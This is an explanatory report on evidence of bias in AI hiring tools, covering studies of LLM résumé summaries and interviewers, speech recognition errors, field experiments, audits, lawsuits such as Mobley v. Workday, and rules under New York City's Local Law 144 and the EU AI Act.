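The best evidence on generated text comes from *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), a paired test of résumé summaries. The researchers built 1,073 synthetic résumés from a US government database of job tasks and matched them with real job advertisements. They made eight versions of each résumé, with a different name for each combination of four races and two sexes. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma then summarized every version for a recruiter. The models produced 982,656 summaries, and the researchers analysed the 928,568 that met their format rules.

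For each summary, the models had to write three sentences stating facts from the résumé and a fourth explaining how well the applicant's experience fitted the job. The models also had to refer to every applicant as "they", and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name, so any difference between versions had to come from the wording.

The factual sentences hardly changed when the name did. Average summary length differed between groups by less than one word, and the average positivity of the language differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. An auditor who compared only these averages would find no meaningful difference between groups.

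The evaluative sentence was less stable. The researchers measured how subjective it was and how much agency it gave the applicant, meaning whether it presented them as someone who acts and takes charge. When a résumé for a chief executive job had an Asian woman's name on it, Llama credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff". When the same résumé had a Black man's name, Llama wrote "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". The first sentence scored 0.08 for agency and the second scored 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1.

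Differences that large were rare. To separate them from ordinary randomness, the researchers ran every prompt twice with the same name and noted the gap that only 5% of these reruns exceeded. They then counted how often changing the name produced a bigger gap. In the three open models, this happened more often than it did in the reruns, especially for some pairs that involved Hispanic or Asian names. In GPT-4o-mini, the rate was close to that of the reruns. The phrase "bias in the tails" in the title refers to this pattern, in which most summaries barely change and a few change a lot.

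To test whether the wording could affect later decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. They gave the models the résumé, the full summary or only the evaluative sentence. The results below are for summaries written by Gemma, whose evaluative sentences varied most.

| Judge | What it read | Résumés with a gap of 2 or more points between names | Pairs of names with opposite decisions |
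| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence only | 20.6% | 10.2% |

The last column uses an assumed pass mark of 6. Eight names make 28 pairs. If *k* of the eight versions pass, then *k*(8 − *k*) pairs contain one pass and one fail. For example, if one version fails, there are 7 such pairs, or 25% of the 28. The table gives the average percentage over 5,000 sets of eight.

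Judges who read the full summary were about as consistent as judges who read the résumé. They were less consistent when they saw only the evaluative sentence, which may well be most of what a busy recruiter reads. Judges who read the full summary were also less consistent in the tenth of cases where the evaluative sentences differed most in agency. In those cases, 15.2% of résumés had a gap of 2 or more points between names when the judge read the full summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé.

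These differences did not consistently favour any group, so the four-fifths rule would not detect them, just as it would not detect GPT-oss-120b's split decisions. Some racial groups scored slightly but consistently higher than others when the judges read the résumés, but this pattern disappeared or became negligible when they read only the evaluative sentence, probably in part because the sentence no longer contained a name.

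It is debatable how much of this is bias. Between 72% and 88% of the large changes occurred where rerunning the prompt with the same name also produced one. In most cases, then, the new name changed a sentence that was already unstable. But swapping names within a racial group was usually less likely to produce a large change than swapping names across groups, so the models were reacting to more than the change in spelling.

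The test used models as judges, and nobody has repeated it with recruiters. The summaries also covered short, tidy résumés, and a model summarizing a half-hour interview has far more to leave out.

*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026), a smaller test of a newer model, found a similar split between facts and descriptions. ChatGPT-5 read fictitious profiles of job-seekers and suggested a job, an industry and three adjectives for each. The suggested jobs and industries did not differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives did (p = 0.002).

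### Tone and encouragement

A chatbot can give two people the same facts and still leave one of them less inclined to apply. The closest evidence comes from a study of career advice, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), by Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues. They wrote 30 requests for advice and made eight versions of each by adding an opening sentence that varied the user's age, gender and nationality, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". They sent every version to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B.

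Neither model refused any requests, but their tone varied. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women, a difference of roughly one word every two or three answers. Llama was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men.

This evidence is weak because the researchers made 224 comparisons (all 28 pairs of identities, on four measures, for both models) without correcting for that number. About 11 would look significant by chance alone. The researchers call their results exploratory. Hedging is also not always worse for the user, since a cautious answer may be more accurate.

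The experiment also could not show whether some people get less information, because the prompt fixed the format and approximate length of every answer. The users stated their age, sex and origin, which an applicant asking about night shifts would rarely do, although the chatbot may have her name or respond to how she writes.

### Misheard speech

A voice interviewer usually turns speech into text before a language model sees it. The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If an applicant says "I led a team of nine on the night shift" and the software writes "left" for "led", the error rate is 10%. It would also be 10% if the software had only left out "the".

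Speech recognition systems make more errors for some groups than for others. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five commercial systems got an average of 35% of Black Americans' words wrong, compared with 19% of white Americans'. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but differences remain. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested five recent systems and found an average error rate of 0.7% for US speakers and much higher rates for every non-native group, with Chinese and Vietnamese speakers among the worst affected. The two best systems had error rates of only 5% to 6% when people read aloud, but reading is easier to transcribe than a spontaneous answer.

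Figures from hiring products are scarce and come from vendors. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* gives an average word error rate below 10% in English for Rev.ai, the service that transcribes its interviews. Some speakers could have a much higher error rate than the average. For example, if nine speakers in ten had an error rate of 8% and the tenth had 22%, the average would be 9.4%. According to The Guardian, Sheard's *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* cites one hiring-software company's figures, which show an error rate below 10% for US speakers but between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers with accents from other countries, with the highest rate for speakers from China.

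A higher transcription error rate for a group does not necessarily lower its interview scores. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, using four automatic systems and human transcribers. The commercial systems were less accurate for some groups in nearly every comparison by first language, race and sex. The researchers then trained scoring models on each kind of transcript and found that the transcription errors did not meaningfully bias the scores.

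That is the strongest evidence on this question from a hiring setting, and it is reassuring about tools that score a complete recorded answer. A long answer probably contains enough correctly transcribed words to make up for the errors. A live chatbot has less speech to work with because it has to react to each reply, including a one-word reply to "Can you work nights?" *You don't understand me!* (2024) compared speech recognition for native and non-native speakers of Swedish and found that the software failed completely more often on short utterances. The words it got wrong for non-native speakers included "understand" and "repeat", which people need when they can't follow a conversation.

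Subtitle errors can also affect how people judge a speaker. For *Lost in Transcription* (2026), Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman showed 207 Americans short talks with accurate or faulty subtitles, using AI voices to give the same speaker an American or an Indian accent. On a five-point scale, faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's rating from 3.98 to 3.48 with the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 with the American one. The viewers did not rate the speaker lower for the Indian accent itself. But if software makes more mistakes with one accent, recruiters who watch recorded interviews with automatic subtitles may rate speakers with that accent lower.

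Almost nothing is known about bias against deaf applicants. Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default* noted in 2019 that speech recognition works poorly for people with a deaf accent. Nobody seems to have published a speech recognition error rate for deaf people in job interviews, although a complaint against HireVue and its customer Intuit concerns this problem.

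### The live interview

HireVue states that all candidates in its scored interviews get the same questions. An LLM interviewer can instead base its next question on the last answer, which creates a new way to treat candidates unequally. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes such an interviewer, built for research outside hiring. It covered the same topics with everyone but worded the questions separately for each person. After ten answers, it asked three to five follow-ups about anything unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic. In a job interview, such a follow-up could give an applicant a second chance or put her on the defensive. If the software had misheard her, she might spend her time clearing up a contradiction that was not in her answers.

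*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) proposes that testers check whether comparable profiles get comparable follow-up questions, whether the chatbot accepts corrections, and whether it recognizes skills that people describe in unusual ways. The paper reports no results from these checks.

The closest experiment that varies the applicant used scripted answers. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified* (2025) had several LLMs score a confident and a hedged answer to each interview question, with equivalent content. The experiment included 20 runs of each version, with ten questions per run. The models consistently scored the confident answers higher, which would hurt any group whose members tend to speak more cautiously. But every applicant got the same questions regardless of their earlier answers, so the test could not show how an interviewer would have responded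 to them.

In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) held live interviews with 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. The interviewer, a lifelike video avatar that ran on GPT-4o-mini, asked four questions about a customer support job and could add short follow-ups. The researchers varied the avatar's appearance so that it shared the participant's race, sex, both or neither. Afterwards, the avatar rejected every participant with the same recorded message.

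Before they were rejected, participants trusted the avatar about equally whether or not it resembled them (around 5.5 on a seven-point scale). Afterward, those who had faced an avatar of another race were more inclined to think their ethnicity had affected how it treated them (an average of 2.19 out of 5, compared with 1.82), though both averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale. Participants also found the outcome less fair when the avatar shared only their race or only their sex (about 2.6 out of 5) than when it shared both or neither (about 2.9). These gaps are small, and the researchers tested many measures, so the odd result for partial matches needs to be replicated before anyone designs an avatar around it.

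The experiment measured how fair the interview felt, so it could not show whether the avatar treated Black and white participants differently. The transcripts included the avatar's words, which might have partly answered that question, but the researchers analysed only what the participants said. A field experiment on AI voice interviews with real applicants also varied the interviewer, not the applicant.

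No published study appears to have put matched applicants through live, multi-turn interviews with an LLM and compared what it asked and told them, so we don't know whether small differences grow or fade during a conversation. If a chatbot mishears an answer, it might ask a pointless follow-up question, leave less time for the applicant's best example and produce a less detailed summary. Or it might ask the applicant to repeat the answer, and the error would do no harm.

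## What is known from tools in use

Some researchers have measured outcomes when employers use AI to interview or screen real applicants. The results are encouraging for hiring efficiency but provide less evidence about bias. Several lawsuits allege discrimination or other unlawful conduct, but these allegations do not establish that it occurred.

### Human and AI interviewers compared

The largest experiment with an AI interviewer took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied the 70,884 applications that the firm received between March and June 2025. The firm randomly assigned the 67,056 that were eligible for an interview to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

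The voice agent combined speech recognition, an LLM and a synthetic voice. It followed the recruiters' interview guide, which had up to 14 topics and allowed tailored follow-ups. At the start, it told applicants that it was an AI. Recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and the applicant's scores on a language test and an analytical test. The experiment therefore shows the effects of using an AI to conduct interviews, but it did not test the use of AI to evaluate applicants.

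| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each), though the first amounts to only one extra offer per 97 applicants. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, and probably gave them more information for judging applicants.

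Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so they may have judged those more generously than their own. If they had lowered their standards, the new hires should have been more likely to leave, but among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the human group. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report, in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, that hired workers' productivity did not decline.

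The evidence on discrimination is much weaker. In a survey, 3.30% of respondents in the AI group said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group (p = 0.02). Jabarian highlights this halving in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* However, only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and the 5.98% represents about 20 people. Applicants also can't see what an interviewer asks anyone else, so they may not notice unequal treatment.

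The results in the table cannot settle the matter either, because they combine men and women. Job offers increased by 12% on average, but the gain could have been much larger for one sex than for the other.

The same problem applies to failed interviews. The voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. An auditor would need to know whether these failures were more common in some groups, such as people whose accents the software handled badly.

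Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a recruiter. In a model based on the same experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, weaker applicants end up worse off if employers treat that choice as a sign of ability than if employers assign interviewers at random. Employers that offer a choice could avoid this by ignoring what the applicant chose when making the hiring decision.

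All these results come from one firm filling entry-level jobs with a fixed interview guide, and Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to high-volume, structured roles. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist.

### Applicants who never finish the interview

An AI interview can also change who stays in the process. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to interview formats. Most had to record audio or video answers on a platform, without an interviewer. A control group had no interview, and 94 people had a live online interview with a human.

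The recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by about 45 percentage points, from roughly 85% to 40%. The live interview reduced it by only 17 points, although with 94 people that estimate is imprecise. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.88 before anyone had scored an answer. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment, only about a quarter of invited applicants completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. An audit that counts only completed interviews would miss any gap between groups that comes from applicants dropping out.

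Avery and colleagues then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool, which may or may not have been an LLM, score the recorded interviews. The AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, while the recruiters gave higher scores to men and to white and Asian applicants. Shortlisting by the AI's scores would have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of minority applicants by over 7 points.

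This difference alone does not show which scores were fairer, but the AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' career success a year later. This is some evidence that the AI wasn't just favouring certain groups, although scores can predict success well overall and still be too high or too low for one group.

### How pooled results hide a gap

The most extensive data on a screening tool in use come from pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software is not an LLM, but its results concealed racial gaps in a way that could affect an audit of any tool.

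Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Pymetrics's own researchers had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier analysis.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance, after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this measure, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

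One way pooling can hide such gaps is by letting opposite biases cancel out. Bana, quoted in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, gives the example of a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. But a gap can disappear even if no job favours the group, as in this invented example:

| Job | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
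| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 1,200 of 1,500 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,340 of 2,000 (67%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants have the higher pass rate overall because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. The provider would find the pooled ratio reassuring, but it would not help someone applying for the finance job.

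The size of the problem at pymetrics is uncertain, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they probably underestimated it, partly because they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. Some of the gaps might be lawful if the games measure skills the jobs require, but the study did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

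The gaps arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it produced. A provider's test before launch therefore does not guarantee how a tool will behave with a particular employer's applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that, in the researchers' view, guidance on New York City's audit law appears to direct auditors to pool data across positions and employers.

A shared provider can affect one person's chances at many employers. In the same data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If the decisions had been independent, that share would have been about 3%, given the tool's average rejection rate of about 42%. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at several companies. In the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, by contrast, the number of applicants rejected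 by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce.

### An audited AI interviewer

Few providers have published bias results for AI interviewers that talk with applicants. Eightfold, which also sells Match Score, did so in *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026). Its interviewer generates questions for each job, asks a follow-up when it classifies an answer as incomplete, and helps score the candidate. Eightfold ran the tests, and an independent firm, BABL AI, audited the results and passed the product.

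The audit compared how often each group scored at or above the overall median. In real interviews from 2025, 74.7% of women and 75.4% of men did so, a ratio of 0.99. Applicants under 40 did so at 0.90 times the rate of those over 40, but the older group had only 121 people, and Eightfold had inferred everyone's age. Eightfold did not know the gender of 1,235 of the 2,880 applicants.

Normally, only about half of applicants score at or above the median. Here almost three quarters did, so at least a fifth must have had exactly the median score. This makes the test less sensitive, because the ratio would not have changed if women had received fewer of the highest scores and more scores at the median.

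Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it had an LLM take interviews as 12 candidate personas with names typical of different groups. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.963. This is evidence that names alone did not greatly affect the scores, but it doesn't show how the interviewer handles real differences in speech, wording or experience.

The published ratios also combine different jobs and cover only scores, so they don't show whether some applicants got more follow-ups or clearer explanations. The audit did not assess disability. It is better evidence than most providers offer, but it did not test for most of the harms specific to conversation.

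### What the UK regulator found

Regulators can inspect parts of a tool that outsiders rarely see. In November 2024, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published the results of its audits of companies that provide AI tools for sourcing, screening and selecting candidates. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred gender or ethnicity from details such as a candidate's name, which is too unreliable for monitoring bias. Some collected more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely.

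The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the providers accepted all of them fully or in part. It also found good practice, including providers that monitored their tools for accuracy and bias. The inspections covered how companies handled data and managed risk, so they do not provide impact ratios that an employer could compare with its own. Zhao and Wei point out that regulators' audits can reveal how systems fail but may leave out providers' names and details of the models. In its 2026 follow-up report, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO looked at employers who use such tools.

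### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit about AI hiring is against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to a 2026 report by the radio station BIN 1230 in Columbus, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could have indicated his race because it mentioned Morehouse College, a historically Black institution.

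Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the first question was whether Mobley could sue it. The court dismissed his original complaint but let him amend it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then supported the argument that a provider could be directly liable.

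In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because it performed screening that they would otherwise have done themselves. She rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue. The ruling did not find Workday liable or release employers from their own liability.

On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard at this stage was low. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, but the court held that the applicants' common injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms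 (Law and the Workplace, 2025). Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have since joined the collective action.

In early 2026, the parties in the Workday suit disputed whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims at all. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that the AARP Foundation, which advocates for older people, wanted to support the plaintiffs on this point. In June, Judge Lin refused to dismiss the California law claims because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

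The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's filings, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that employers decide whom to reject, and that each one chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them.

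The lawsuit challenges three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the employer's requirements, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. These descriptions do not show whether the features use an LLM, and none is of a chatbot. The proposed classes also cover six years of applications, including years before LLM hiring tools were common. The case therefore matters for provider liability in general but offers little evidence about LLMs.

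Workday also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and almost 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence about bias, because people join such a lawsuit after being rejected or ignored. A useful comparison would use the selection rates of all applicants by group, with and without the feature. According to Workday, the data the parties exchanged do not include applicants' ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

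According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), both of Workday's requests were still pending in late November, with a hearing set for 9 March 2027. Almost four years after Mobley sued, the court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### Complaints about secrecy and access

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, two job seekers argue that Eightfold's assessments of applicants are consumer reports, like the background checks that employers buy. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to know about such reports, see them and dispute errors. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiled information about them and scored them without giving them these rights. Eightfold replied that it uses data that candidates or its customers provide and does not scrape social media.

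The plaintiffs do not need to prove bias to win. If courts accept their argument, applicants might be able to find and correct a false statement in an AI-generated assessment, even if the tool treats all groups equally on average.

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint against Intuit and HireVue with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. They allege that Intuit required her to take a HireVue video interview and refused her request for human captioning. Intuit then turned her down and advised her in its feedback to practise "active listening".

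Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, while HireVue said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in the interview. If HireVue is right, no algorithm scored her speech. The complaint about captions would still stand, because an applicant who cannot follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether a person or software judges the answers.

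## What the law requires before a hiring tool is used

Under most discrimination law, an employer can use any hiring tool but is responsible for the results. A few newer laws also require certain steps before the tool is used on applicants. New York City requires an independent audit, and from December 2027 the EU will require the provider to assess the tool before selling it. The newer state laws mostly require employers to tell applicants about the tool. No US federal law requires a bias test before launch, and since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning the disparate impact cases that gave employers a strong reason to run one.

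| Law | Duty before use | Who must act | Chatbots covered | If there is a gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Audit, published results, notice | Employer, with an independent auditor | Those that score, classify or recommend | Publish it; there is no pass mark |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from 2 December 2027) | Risk management, bias checks, conformity assessment | Provider | Those that filter or evaluate applicants | Reduce the risk; there is no set ratio |
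| EU AI Act, transparency rule (since August 2026) | Tell people they are talking to an AI | Provider | Almost all | Not addressed |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Notice | Employer | Those that materially influence a decision | Ordinary discrimination law applies |
| California employment rules (since October 2025) | None, but testing counts as evidence | Employer | Those that help make a decision | Possible liability |
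| Illinois Human Rights Act (since January 2026) | Notice | Employer | Probably any used in recruitment | A discriminatory effect is unlawful |
| US federal law | None | Nobody | Any used to select applicants | Possible liability, though the government now disputes how far it extends |

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

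The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the method for a bias audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

The law sets no minimum ratio. If the warehouse firm's tool had an impact ratio of 0.5 for Black women, the firm could publish that number and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Someone who sued the firm under another law could still use the number to help their case.

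A new tool has no results from the employer's own applicants, so the rule lets a first-time user rely on an audit of other employers' data, or on test data if there is too little real data. The warehouse firm could meet the requirement before launch even if no one had tested the tool on the firm's jobs or with its settings. The pymetrics data showed that acceptable pooled results can hide large gaps in individual positions.

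The rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors must work out for themselves how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems that included the choice of metrics, the reliability of the data and the groups covered. Their firm developed software for these audits, so they have both a commercial interest in the subject and direct experience of it.

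### Which chatbots New York's definition covers

The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", according to the definition quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie. That output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in an employment decision. The city's rule also lists tags and rankings as simplified output, and excludes tools that only translate or transcribe text.

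The authors of the law had scoring software in mind, so its application to chatbots takes some interpretation:

| What the warehouse firm's chatbot does | Is there simplified output? |
| --- | --- |
| Answers questions about pay and shifts | No, because it produces nothing about the candidate |
| Offers every applicant an interview time | No |
| Transcribes a voice interview | No, the rule excludes this |
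| Reads "I could do some nights" and marks the applicant as unavailable | Probably, because it classifies the person |
| Interviews the applicant and gives a rating | Yes |
| Interviews the applicant and writes a summary in prose | Unclear, but probably not |
| Ends that summary with "recommend for second interview" | Yes |

A summary could damage an applicant's chances as much as a low rating, but whether the law applies may depend on a single sentence added to the summary. A yes-or-no question about working night shifts would probably fall outside the law's definition, even if the software rejected everyone who pressed "no", because a fixed rule written by a person involves no machine learning.

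The law covers a chatbot that rates candidates only if its output is used to "substantially assist or replace" a decision. According to National Law Review, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A firm that tells recruiters to give the rating the same weight as the résumé can therefore argue that the law does not apply, but recruiters may rely on the rating more than they were told to.

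When the law does cover a chatbot, the audit measures only its scores or selections, not how it talks to applicants.

### Few employers publish audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audit reports for 18 employers and notices for 13. Groves and colleagues, cited by Gaebler and colleagues, separately counted 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

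The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that theirs fall outside the definition. Employers make that judgment themselves and do not have to publish it, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". This discretion also makes the published audits a poor sample, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

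The city has done little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives figures from the audit. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17. The city had received only two complaints about these tools. The auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a tool, and the city routed only three correctly.

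The low number of complaints is weak evidence that applicants are content, because applicants often do not know that an AI tool is screening them, according to the Comptroller's summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement that relies on complaints will miss employers who never disclosed the tool.

The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Law firms and vendors expect stricter enforcement, although they sell help with compliance. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could lead to changes, but the law itself doesn't make the audit stricter.

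### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for recruitment or selection, in particular to target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. This clearly includes a chatbot that interviews and rates applicants. The act places most of the obligations on the provider.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must:

- identify risks to people's rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9);
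- examine the training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them (Article 10);
- write technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it (Articles 11 and 14);
- complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets these requirements (Article 43).

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside auditor has to examine the system. The act does not set a maximum gap between groups. If the provider finds a gap, it has to reduce the risk and judge whether what remains is acceptable. If it learns after the sale that the system breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw or disable it. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher of the two applies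 to large companies.

The data requirement in Article 10 is hard to apply to tools built on LLMs, because a firm that sells an interview chatbot has usually licensed the model from another company and cannot inspect the model's training text. The firm can examine any data it used to adapt the model, and it can test the finished chatbot. It is uncertain how much more Article 10 requires of the firm.

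The employer has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. Most private employers don't need to complete the act's fundamental rights impact assessment. But if the warehouse firm prompts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it changes the system's purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25, with all the provider's duties.

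#### Does a scheduling chatbot count?

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system in a high-risk area if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". A chatbot that offers every shortlisted applicant the same free interview times would probably qualify. The provider must record why it considers the system exempt before selling it.

The exemption is easy to lose. If the warehouse firm lets the scheduling chatbot ask about night shifts first, and offers no interview to people who hesitate, the chatbot is filtering applications and is no longer exempt. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people, which in EU law means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. A chatbot that gave the earliest interviews to the applicants it rated most reliable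 would be high-risk, even if its provider sold it as a calendar assistant.

#### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, still applies from 2 August 2026. It covers the scheduling chatbot as well as the interviewing one, but it only requires disclosure, so a provider could comply without testing for bias.

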